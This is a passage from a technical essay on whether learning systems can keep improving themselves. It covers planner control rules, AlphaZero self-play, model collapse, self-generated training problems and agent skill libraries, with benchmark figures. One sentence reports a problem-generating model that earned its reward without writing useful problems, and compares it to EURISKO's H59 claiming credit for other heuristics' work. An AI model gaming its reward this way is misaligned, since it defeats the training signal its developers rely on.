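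It is harder to call the planner's slowdown overfitting, because a control rule from explanation-based learning follows logically from the description of the domain. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry still call it overfitting "from a high-level perspective", since rules that suit the training problems may not suit others. They tested a problem solver that kept every rule it learned. In two of their domains, it needed the least matching on test problems after three or four training problems, and more after that. But in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, Chaudhry and Holder grant that the cause is less obvious here than in inductive learning.

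The two failures also respond differently to more training. More examples usually reduce overfitting, because accidental patterns average out. But a planner that keeps every rule gets slower with more training problems, even if those problems perfectly represent the ones it will later have to solve. Holder's curves show that performance can peak and then decline in many kinds of learner, but they don't show that the decline has the same cause in each. A fix for one failure may therefore do nothing for the other.

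### What a network of fixed size pays instead

A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. To use the network, a computer runs a forward pass, which carries an input through the layers by multiplication and addition. A simple network with a million weights needs about a million multiplications per input, and training doesn't change that number, even after a billion examples.

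In Francis and Ram's formula, this makes R, the time spent consulting learned knowledge at each step, a constant. Learning can reduce the number of states a program has to search without making each state slower to process, so swamping can't happen. A language model can still become slower if training leads it to write longer answers, and a model that also consults notes outside its weights again has to spend time searching them.

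The disadvantage is that all the knowledge shares the same weights. Soar could learn a new chunk without changing the old ones, but training a neural network on something new can change weights that earlier knowledge depends on, causing the network to forget. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this risk for models that train repeatedly on their own text, which can lose earlier skills in each round.

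A network's capacity is also limited. Developers can build a larger network, but every forward pass then takes more computation, even for easy inputs. In effect, they choose the match cost in advance, and the network has to fit what it learns into the resulting capacity.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained in 2017 entirely on games against itself. Its neural network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

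Before each move in a game, the program searches by running 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probability. A move's bonus halves after the first visit and keeps shrinking with further visits, so the search tries other moves unless the first ones keep leading to good positions.

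The program then picks its move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. If the estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the search's visit shares, π. The third term keeps the weights, θ, from becoming too large.

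Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search visits it in 800 of the 1,600 simulations because the positions that follow score well. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50 per cent. The next search starts from this better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead, which gives the network an even better target.

This loop has more feedback than PRODIGY/EBL had, because a better network improves the data that the next network learns from. It is still not full recursive self-improvement, since the training method, the form of the search and the size of the network stayed as DeepMind's researchers had designed them.

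DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero "its own teacher", but this is only partly right, because the rules of Go supply information that the network doesn't have. They determine which position follows each move in the search and how the finished game is scored. If the network were trained to predict its own preferred moves without looking ahead, there would be nothing to drive its improvement.

### How strong the players became

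The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues did not see the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect.

A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 per cent of their games. When the large network played without search, choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, its rating was only 3,055, slightly below that of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. So 2,130 points of the final strength depended on search during the game, which required a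 great many forward passes, each taking a fixed amount of computation.

AlphaGo Zero had a filter much like the ones in the planners. After each round of training, the new network played the best one so far and replaced it only if it won 55 per cent of the games. The successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and updated one network continually. It learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with almost the same settings for all three. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report these training figures:

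| Game | Training time | Games against itself | Time to overtake a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

The times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 processor-hours for the games alone. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which illustrates learned knowledge replacing search.

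AlphaZero kept improving without a filter on each update, whereas the planners built by Minton and by Gratch and DeJong could not safely go without one. This was plausibly because AlphaZero's training data already contained an evaluation signal. Every game had a true result, so a bad update would tend to produce lost games or wrong predictions, which later training could correct. In PRODIGY/EBL, a control rule kept by mistake continued to take up time until it was removed.

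However, the skill did not transfer to other games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Playing 44 million games of chess improved AlphaZero's chess but not its ability to learn.

### How strength grows with computation

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the returns to more training by using AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The game suits this purpose because another program can play perfectly on boards of this size, which gives the ratings a fixed maximum.

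Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points between random play and perfect play. If one unit of computation gives a certain rating, the next 500 points take 9 more units, the 500 after that 90, and the 500 after those 900. The returns are positive but diminish steeply. They stop at perfect play, and each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed to reach perfect play by seven. Individual networks followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off.

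How steep this looks depends partly on the scale, because Elo measures the logarithm of the odds of winning. Jones found that, anywhere between the two extremes, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games, which is odds of two to one. Doubling the computation therefore roughly doubles playing strength when strength is measured in odds, and returns hardly diminish before the ceiling. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) likewise found that strength measured in odds rises as a power of computation in Connect Four and Pentago, another board game won by making a line.

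Neither scale gives a value for r, because winning at Hex produces no research and doesn't give the player more processors or a better training method.

Jones also measured how training trades off against search during play. Ten times as much training allowed about fifteen times less search for the same strength, until only a single step of search remained. Control rules were also supposed to reduce search through learning. The network's tradeoff held over a wide range because more training doesn't make the network slower to run.

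### When larger networks played worse

A true evaluation signal did not guarantee improvement in every game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero players of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a West African game of capturing seeds. Strength rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. The players had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

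Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how these games end. In both, players remove pieces until almost none are left, so millions of different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions turn up often in the training data but hardly matter, because even an unguided search can find the right move. The larger networks predicted these late positions more accurately than the smaller ones did, but opening positions less accurately. In the largest Oware network, the error on opening positions fell early in training, leveled off, and then rose, while the error on late positions kept falling.

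One hypothesis is that late positions resist forgetting because their outcomes are nearly settled. The value of an opening position changes as the players improve, so the network has to keep relearning it and can forget it. The remedy isn't obvious, because leaving all the late positions out of the training data does not solve the problem.

This decline resembles the utility problem more closely than anything else in the AlphaZero literature. Correct knowledge about unimportant positions displaced knowledge that won games, because the network was short of capacity rather than time. The result gives some support to reading the utility problem as a limit on self-improvement, since removing the match cost let interference appear in its place. But Neumann and Gros found no such decline in Connect Four or Pentago, and they note that the range of positions in Go and chess doesn't narrow towards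 the end in the same way. The decline may come from a fault in how the method weights its training data.

### Copying without a check

A language model learns to predict text, so developers can train it on text that another model wrote. The training procedure doesn't test whether that text is any good. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. In what they call model collapse, the models first lose rare kinds of output and later converge on a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

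The main cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the items a model produces, and the next model trains on a thousand items. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, even a model that matched the sample perfectly would never produce it. Each generation risks losing more phrases, and nothing brings the lost ones back. The networks' limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors.

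In the main experiment, the researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting the real articles. Given a passage on medieval church builders, the first model continued with somewhat confused sentences about architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance declined only slightly when every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data.

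Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data, including the original stories.

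They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If generated data replace the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below about 1.64 times the starting error, however many generations follow. A larger dataset isn't enough if each generation trains only on synthetic data. Generation i then adds 1/i as much as the first, and the sum of this harmonic series has no limit.

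Keeping a fixed reference prevented collapse in this experiment. A human author wasn't necessary, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories.

One exception in the same study is a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. A model that avoids collapse has also not necessarily improved. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

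### Language models that set their own problems

In 2025 and 2026 many researchers tried to improve language models by having them practise on problems the models had written themselves. Typically one copy of the model proposes problems and another tries to solve them. Training rewards both copies, the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. As in Go, the challenge rises with the learner's ability. But a Go position always has a correct result under the rules, whereas a maths problem written by a model may be ambiguous, and the model's answer may be wrong.

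*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) contrasts two early systems. In R-Zero, the model generates both questions and answers, with no outside check. In Absolute Zero, the tasks involve code, and a computer runs the Python to check the answer.

One common way to grade without an answer key is to let the model try a question several times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. Training on the result strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 60 per cent of independent attempts and makes the same mistake in the rest. A vote over nine attempts is right about 73 per cent of the time, so training on it should help. If the model is right in only 40 per cent of attempts, the vote is right about 27 per cent of the time, and training on it makes the model worse.

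This explains how a model can improve for a while with no new information. On many questions, the model already gives the right answer more often than any other, and training makes it give that answer consistently. Researchers call this sharpening. Like PRODIGY/EBL's learning, sharpening makes better use of what the system already has. The improvement stops once the model gives the same answer every time, because voting then adds nothing.

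The reported gains fit this account, although the experiments are short. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) presents EasyRL, which combines a limited set of labelled problems with labels that the model makes itself. Over three rounds, the self-made labels became more accurate, even as the system moved to harder problems. Starting with easy problems should help, because the model's preferred answer is then usually right. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent on visual maths after three rounds without external data. After two more rounds, its average accuracy had reached 56.6 per cent and was still rising.

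Five rounds are too few to show whether such gains last, and surveys of the field suggest they usually don't. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), these systems often plateau or collapse after only a few rounds. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* names unreliable internal feedback as the main obstacle and treats model collapse as a separate one.

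*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) collects several explanations for the plateau. One study of long runs attributes it to a problem generator that found ways to earn its reward without writing useful problems, much as EURISKO's H59 received credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Another links it to a loss of variety in the model's attempts, which matters because training can only reinforce an answer that the model produces at least occasionally. This explanation could apply even when a program grades every answer perfectly.

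### Grading by program, proof and search

Running code has a large advantage over voting because its result doesn't depend on the model's ability, so it is as reliable in the fiftieth round as in the first. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, has the same advantage in mathematics. Software tests are weaker because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input.

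None of these checks measures whether a problem was worth solving. A model that proposes its own problems could fill the training data with valid but trivial theorems, as AM filled its agenda with numbers that are both odd and even. Most subjects have no such check, which is why Absolute Zero used only coding tasks.

Some systems try to bring in outside information without an exact checker. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a model that writes its own research questions and answers them with a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it moves on to questions that need more steps. The method uses no human-written questions or answers, but it relies on documents the model didn't write. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human examples and selects problems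 of medium difficulty.

These systems differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the evaluation signal. Guo, Wu and Yiu come closer in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) by changing only how they filter the data. They trained two language models of about seven billion weights on their own output for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish, and measured compositionality, which is how regularly the meaning of an expression depends on its parts. Without a filter, compositionality rose at first and then fell. Keeping outputs according to how well they served a task prevented the fall, but discarding outputs at random did not.

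The early rise shows that short experiments can mislead, since someone who stopped after a few generations would have reported self-improvement. Random filtering failed, so the benefit came from which outputs were kept, not from having fewer of them. But compositionality is only one property of language, and sustaining it for ten generations is not the same as continuing to improve. Selection may not be necessary in every setting. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theory in which repeated training on generated data leads to a stable structure instead of degradation, though only for networks much simpler than a language model.

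In these cases, therefore, systems with an outside evaluation signal usually kept improving and systems without one usually declined. There were exceptions: self-graded models improved for several rounds without such a signal, and the larger Oware networks got worse despite having one. AlphaGo Zero has the best record of sustained improvement, and it could check its play against exact rules in tens of millions of games. The fault reading predicts that record for a system with constant match cost and a sound signal. The record is weaker evidence about systems that have to improve at open-ended work, where a trial can take weeks and there are no exact rules for judging the result.

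## Language-model agents that write their own skills

An agent built on a language model can learn while its weights stay fixed. It writes down a procedure that seems to work, saves it as a file, and reads it again when a later task needs it. The agent therefore has to search a growing store, as the planners and Soar did.

### How a skill library works

A skill is a written procedure for a kind of task. It usually has a name, a short description and a body of instructions, and may include scripts or reference files. The agent keeps its skills in a skill library. When a task begins, the model receives only the skills' names and descriptions. If a skill seems useful, the model loads its body into its context, which is the text the model can process at one time. If the library is too large to list, a search tool first selects a shortlist.

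Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft in 2023, was an early example. Developers have since settled on a common file format for skills, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public and partner collections. The median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long. (A token here is a fragment of text, not a partial match as in Soar.) At that length, 200 skills would fill 240,000 tokens, so agents load only the ones they choose.

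| Step | Rule learner such as PRODIGY/EBL | Agent with a skill library |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Explains a success or failure and derives a rule | Reads the record of a task and writes instructions |
| Storing | Conditions and a conclusion in a formal language | A description and a body in ordinary prose |
| Finding | Tests the conditions of every rule at every state | Compares descriptions with the task, often only once |
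| Using | Applies the rule automatically | Reads the instructions, and may not follow them |
| What a larger store uses up | Match time | Context space and search effort, with more chances of a wrong choice |

Searching the skill library once per task takes little time, as in case-based reasoning. The more important difference from the earlier planners is that a skill can make an answer wrong. A language model guesses from a one-line description whether a skill applies, and the skill's instructions may be false. A planner applies a control rule only when its conditions hold, and the rule can waste time but can't make a plan wrong. The programs of the 1980s therefore mostly got slower, while these agents get more answers wrong. The two failures overlap a little, because most tests limit an agent's steps, and an agent that wastes too many fails the task.

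### Skills written without practice

Li and colleagues tested whether agents perform better with skills they write themselves. In the February 2026 version of their study, they gave 84 tasks to seven pairings of a model with agent software and graded the results with test programs. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. In another condition, which only five of the pairings could run, the agent wrote its own procedures for the task before attempting it. The pass rate for those five fell by an average of 1.3 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, called this the most direct evidence so far and asked for independent replication.

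In this test, the agent wrote for a single task before attempting it, so the result concerns the quality of one skill, not the effects of accumulating many. Like PRODIGY/EBL's rules, a skill written this way contains only information the system already had. Human authors could add facts that the model lacked or would not have used unprompted. In one task, the agent had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Its pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent when it had a skill naming the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses.

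The human-written skills may also have fitted the tasks unusually well. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood task whose three skills gave the agent the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the flood days. That is close to a worked solution, so ordinary skills would probably add less than 16 points.

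In a later version of *SkillsBench*, with 87 tasks and newer models, one session is instructed to write skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then gets the task and the skills. Agents given these skills had pass rates well below those of the same agents without skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
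| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues read a few runs to find out why. In one, the skill gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres. The agent ran the attached script without questioning it and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the error may have been in the benchmark as much as in the skill. In another run, Claude Code spent so long writing the skill that it never produced the file the task required.

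Neither problem explains much of the 11-point drop for the other two agents, Codex and Gemini. In ten of the twelve runs that Li and colleagues checked, these agents never opened the skills, so the skills couldn't have misled them in those runs. The agents had also written their skills before starting the task, so the writing took no time away from it.

Even the skills written by people lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed a sound but elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. This is the closest case here to an expensive chunk, because the knowledge is correct but takes too much work to apply.

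*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment tasks, also found that skills an agent writes for immediate use generally don't help. The agent had to write the skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, and nobody had checked the skill's instructions. The paper suggests that such skills might still be useful if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks.

Some evidence now supports that suggestion. *Skill∞* (October 2026) optimises skills automatically from a generic starting point. Its skills gave a pass rate of 60.7 per cent on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4 for human-written skills, 45.5 for no skills and 42.9 for skills the model wrote without further work. So the February result seems to hold for first drafts, but not for everything a model can write.

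### Choosing the wrong skill, or none

A good skill helps only if the agent picks it. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured how this changes as the skill library grows. They selected 38 task-model pairs in which human-written skills clearly helped. Each agent first had only the helpful skills, then the same skills within libraries of 52, 102 and 202. The additional skills came from other tasks in the benchmark and were not designed to mislead.

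To separate the causes, Song and Wei sorted the runs by whether the agent had loaded only helpful skills, at least one unhelpful skill, or no skills. The overall pass rate can fall because runs move to a less successful group, which is an effect of selection. It can also fall because runs within a group succeed less often, which Song and Wei attribute to the longer list of skill descriptions in the context.

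| Library | Drop in pass rate | From selection | From crowded context | Runs that loaded only helpful skills | Runs that loaded no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | – | – | – | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 52 skills | 8 points | 3 | 6 | 80.3% | 16.1% |
| 102 skills | 14 points | 8 | 6 | 64.4% | 28.3% |
| 202 skills | 21 points | 14 | 7 | 52.6% | 38.5% |

(The two parts don't always add up to the total because of rounding.)

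Song and Wei call the selection effect skill shadowing, because a skill with a similar description can hide the right one. For example, in a task that involved counting coins in a Mario video, the agent chose a skill for extracting video frames over the ones that would have helped. More often, though, the agents failed by loading nothing. With 202 skills, 45 per cent of the runs that loaded only helpful skills succeeded, compared with 7 per cent of those that loaded none. The large library moved about 27 per cent of all runs from the first group to the second. That shift alone accounts for roughly 10 of the 14 points.

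The 21-point drop is measured against a library that contains only the right skills, which no real user has, so it doesn't show that 202 skills are worse than none. Song and Wei also chose cases in which skills provided a benefit that could be lost.

The effect of crowded context is harder to assess. Among runs that loaded only helpful skills, the pass rate fell by 7 points, from 52 to 45 per cent. This hints at a real effect, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 13, so the true effect could be zero.

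Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, looked at selection alone, using made-up skills and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both picked the right skill more than 90 per cent of the time from libraries of up to 20, but only about 20 per cent of the time from 200. The results fit the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

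where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, and κ is the size at which accuracy has halved. That size was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The exponent γ was above 1.5 for both, so beyond that size doubling the library more than halves the accuracy, or comes close to it.

Similarity between skills caused more trouble than the number of skills. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li gave each skill a lookalike, such as one that computes an average beside one that computes a sum, accuracy fell by 7 to 30 percentage points. Growing libraries probably become harder to search largely because they contain more lookalikes. Li's early results suggest that choosing a category first and then a skill within it restores much of the lost accuracy.

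The limit reading predicts new losses such as more frequent wrong choices. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. With the 202-skill library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 loaded only helpful skills in 81 per cent of runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29 per cent. Better models or better skill descriptions might remove most of the remaining loss, which would support the fault reading. Nobody has tested this on self-written libraries large enough to settle the question.

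### Thirty-four thousand real skills

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of retrieval, with 34,198 skills from public repositories. They made the conditions more realistic step by step, and each model searched for skills itself.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has to load the skills written for the task | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Agent chooses whether to load them | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
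| Agent searches the whole collection, which includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude, the gain over having no skills shrank from 20 points to 3. The other two models did slightly worse than they would have with no skills. Liu and colleagues think these two models spent effort following unhelpful instructions, while Claude, the stronger model, was better at ignoring them. In the hardest condition, Claude loaded a skill in only 16 per cent of runs.

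Several things change from the top of the table to the bottom, so the decline can't be attributed to the size of the collection alone. Claude's score had already fallen to 43.5 per cent in a condition with only five skills, some of them distractions. When Claude searched the whole collection, its best method put about two thirds of the right skills among the first five results, so it often never saw the others. The last step removes the good skills altogether, so no search method could find them.

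### Does accumulation itself do harm?

Unlike these experiments, *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent that fills its own library over a long run, the case closest to PRODIGY/EBL and Soar. It defines library drift as a state in which the accumulated skills lower an agent's expected success below that of the same agent without skills. The utility problem has almost the same definition, with speed in place of success. *Library Drift*, *SkillsBench*, Song and Wei, and Liu and colleagues all cite no work on the utility problem, so the comparison with rule learners does not come from them. Xiaoxiao Li does draw on older research, but mainly from psychology, including the finding that people recall a fact more slowly when many other facts share the same cue.

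Zhang and colleagues built an agent called Ratchet and gave it 100 short Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. The agent learned from 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 40 in each of 100 rounds. When at least three failures shared a pattern, the model wrote a new skill. For each later problem, the model chose one skill or none from a shortlist. The library could hold 50 active skills, and Ratchet retired skills with poor records. The success rate rose from about 26 to 58 per cent.

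They then changed one part at a time.

| Version of Ratchet | Gain in success rate over the run |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 points |
| Writes skills but never uses them | 0.2 points |
| Always uses the top search result | 7.7 points |
| No guidance on how to write skills | 18.7 points |
| Retires skills after little evidence | −1.9 points |
| Room for 100 skills instead of 50 | 31.7 points |

The third row shows that the agent lost about three quarters of the gain when it could not reject skills the search returned.

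The paper attributes library drift to unlimited accumulation, but every version of Ratchet ran with a limit. The closest test doubled the limit and gave nearly the same average, although individual runs ranged from 17 to 44 points. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with a managed library can improve a great deal, but not that the agent would have declined with an unmanaged one.

Only the version that retired skills too readily ended below its starting point, and its loss was smaller than one test problem in 40. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small samples, because the agent judged a skill after 20 uses instead of 100. Their scoring formula may also be a cause. A skill's score is its successes minus its failures, divided by its uses, so it is zero when half the attempts succeed. Without skills, the agent solved less than a third of these problems. A skill that raised this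 to 45 per cent would be very useful, but it would score −0.1 and that version would delete it. COMPOSER avoided this mistake by estimating the time a rule would save the current planner.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far performance can fall. With their settings, the limit is 35 percentage points below the no-skill success rate of 26 per cent. That is below zero, so it rules nothing out. Learning also lengthened the runs. A standard run took 6.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the version that never used its skills.

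### Testing each edit before keeping it

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a much better evaluation signal. In its main test, MedAgentBench, the agent looks up and updates electronic health records on a simulated hospital server. After each batch of 48 tasks, the model groups its failures by cause and proposes up to four edits to the library, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The agent then tries each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had solved and half failed.

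GRASP accepts an edit only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks no more of the solved tasks than the current library does. Suppose a rerun of the current library solves 3 of the 18 previously failed tasks and fails 2 of the 18 previously solved ones. GRASP accepts an edit that solves 7 and fails 2, a net gain of 4 over the current library. An edit that solves 9 and fails 4 has the same net gain, but GRASP rejects it because it fails two more of the previously solved tasks than the current library does. Rerunning the current library each time serves the same purpose as COMPOSER's fresh start after every adopted rule, though GRASP has no statistical test for lucky results.

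With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the success rate on new tasks of the same types rose from 40.6 to 88.8 per cent. Moll and colleagues examined the parts of the method to see which had caused the improvement.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Applies every edit, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |
| Applies every edit, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
| Tests four proposals, then picks one at random | 67.2% |
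| Tests edits, but can only add skills | 80.2% |
| Tests edits, but tolerates new failures | 81.8% |
| Full method | 88.8% |

Moll and colleagues conclude from the second row that writing skills without validation is no better than having none. That is true with one proposal per batch, but with four, writing skills without validation gained about 23 points, so the conclusion is too strong as a general claim. Every version also had a coarse check, because they restored whichever saved library had scored best on a separate set of tasks. Testing each edit still added about 25 points.

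A good signal was not enough to produce gains on unfamiliar types of task. Moll and colleagues added the same test to five other methods that store notes, rules or skills. With one proposal at a time, all five improved on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on unfamiliar types. GRASP improved on both. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, in which the model can rewrite and delete skills as well as add them.

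GRASP supports the fault reading on the first point, since the harm stopped and large gains followed in the setting it was developed for. Whether useful changes would keep coming is less clear. Accuracy had settled above 85 per cent by the third of five passes through the training tasks, and the final libraries held about five skills on average, similar to the four rules that COMPOSER kept in STRIPS. With scores that high, the agent may have been running out of failures to learn from. But in a more open-ended test, in which the agent operates a computer through typed commands, GRASP added only 0.9 points even though scores were far below the maximum.

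Skills that passed the test could still lower performance on other tasks. With its GRASP library, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate fell from 83.6 to 67.0 per cent on unfamiliar tasks from a second version of the medical benchmark, although the runs varied widely. Every library that Moll and colleagues brought in from another benchmark lowered the score on a third medical benchmark, which uses a different format for calling tools. PRODIGY/EBL's filter had the same weakness outside Minton's three domains.

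GRASP's testing takes a lot of computation, about 411 extra agent runs per batch of 48 tasks. In return, the finished library adds about 5,600 tokens to the context, while the notes and skills of several rival methods grew to between 34,000 and 53,000 tokens.

### When unfiltered memory helps

Stored experience sometimes helps without such a test. Evo-MedAgent, one of the rival methods, saves past cases and general rules and retrieves the most relevant ones. It tracks how useful each rule has been but does not test new entries before storing them. In Moll and colleagues' experiments, it raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 40.6 to 67.8 per cent but made no difference with GPT-4.1.

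The results also varied widely between runs of the same method. Evo-MedAgent's five runs with gpt-oss-120b had a standard deviation of 14 points, and in training its accuracy could change by more than 20 points from one pass to the next. An even simpler method adds a note after every failure and never deletes one. On the unfamiliar tasks of the second benchmark, it raised gpt-oss-120b from 75 to 82 per cent and lowered DeepSeek from 84 to 65. Someone who ran either experiment once, with one model, could have concluded either that accumulated memory helps or that it hurts.

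Public skills can help too, even though nobody wrote them for the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Liu and colleagues' collection raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.7 to 61.4 per cent and Kimi from 46.6 to 50.6, while Qwen hardly changed. When Liu and colleagues then let the agent attempt the task, judge its own attempt and combine the useful parts of several skills into a new one, Claude's score rose to 65.5 per cent.

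The agent never saw the official tests while it did this, so it had to rely on its own judgement. The method worked when the search had already found relevant material. On the SkillsBench tasks, it raised Claude's score from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the collection included the skills written for the task, but the score went from 38.4 to 37.9 when it did not. With those skills in the collection, the method lowered Kimi's score, possibly because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful. Training a network on its own grading has a similar weakness.

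### Improving the skill writer

In most of these systems, the part that writes the skills stays the same, like the rule generator in COMPOSER. Ratchet writes its skills according to a guidance document, and removing that document reduced its gain by 43 per cent. Letting the system improve its skill writing by revising the guidance every ten rounds brought little further benefit. The gain rose from 32.8 to 37.2 points, but the run took 55 per cent longer, and two versions that only dropped a check for duplicate skills did about as well.

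A more capable model can write more useful skills. On unfamiliar medical tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the library it had written for itself and 78 per cent of the time with one written by GPT-5.4. Stronger models also did worse with libraries written by weaker models than with their own. This is one of the things a feedback loop would need, but GPT-5.4's ability came from OpenAI's training, not from its skill library.

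*SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao et al., 2026) trains the skill writer itself, so its weights change. After each task, the agent has to add a skill, revise one or leave the library alone. To reward this decision, the system runs four related tasks with the old library and again with the edited one. A failed task scores 0, and a solved task scores 1 plus the share of allowed steps left unused, so a solution that uses half the steps scores 1.5. The reward is the average improvement in score, plus a small bonus if more tasks improved than got worse. During training, the system keeps an edit only if the reward is positive.

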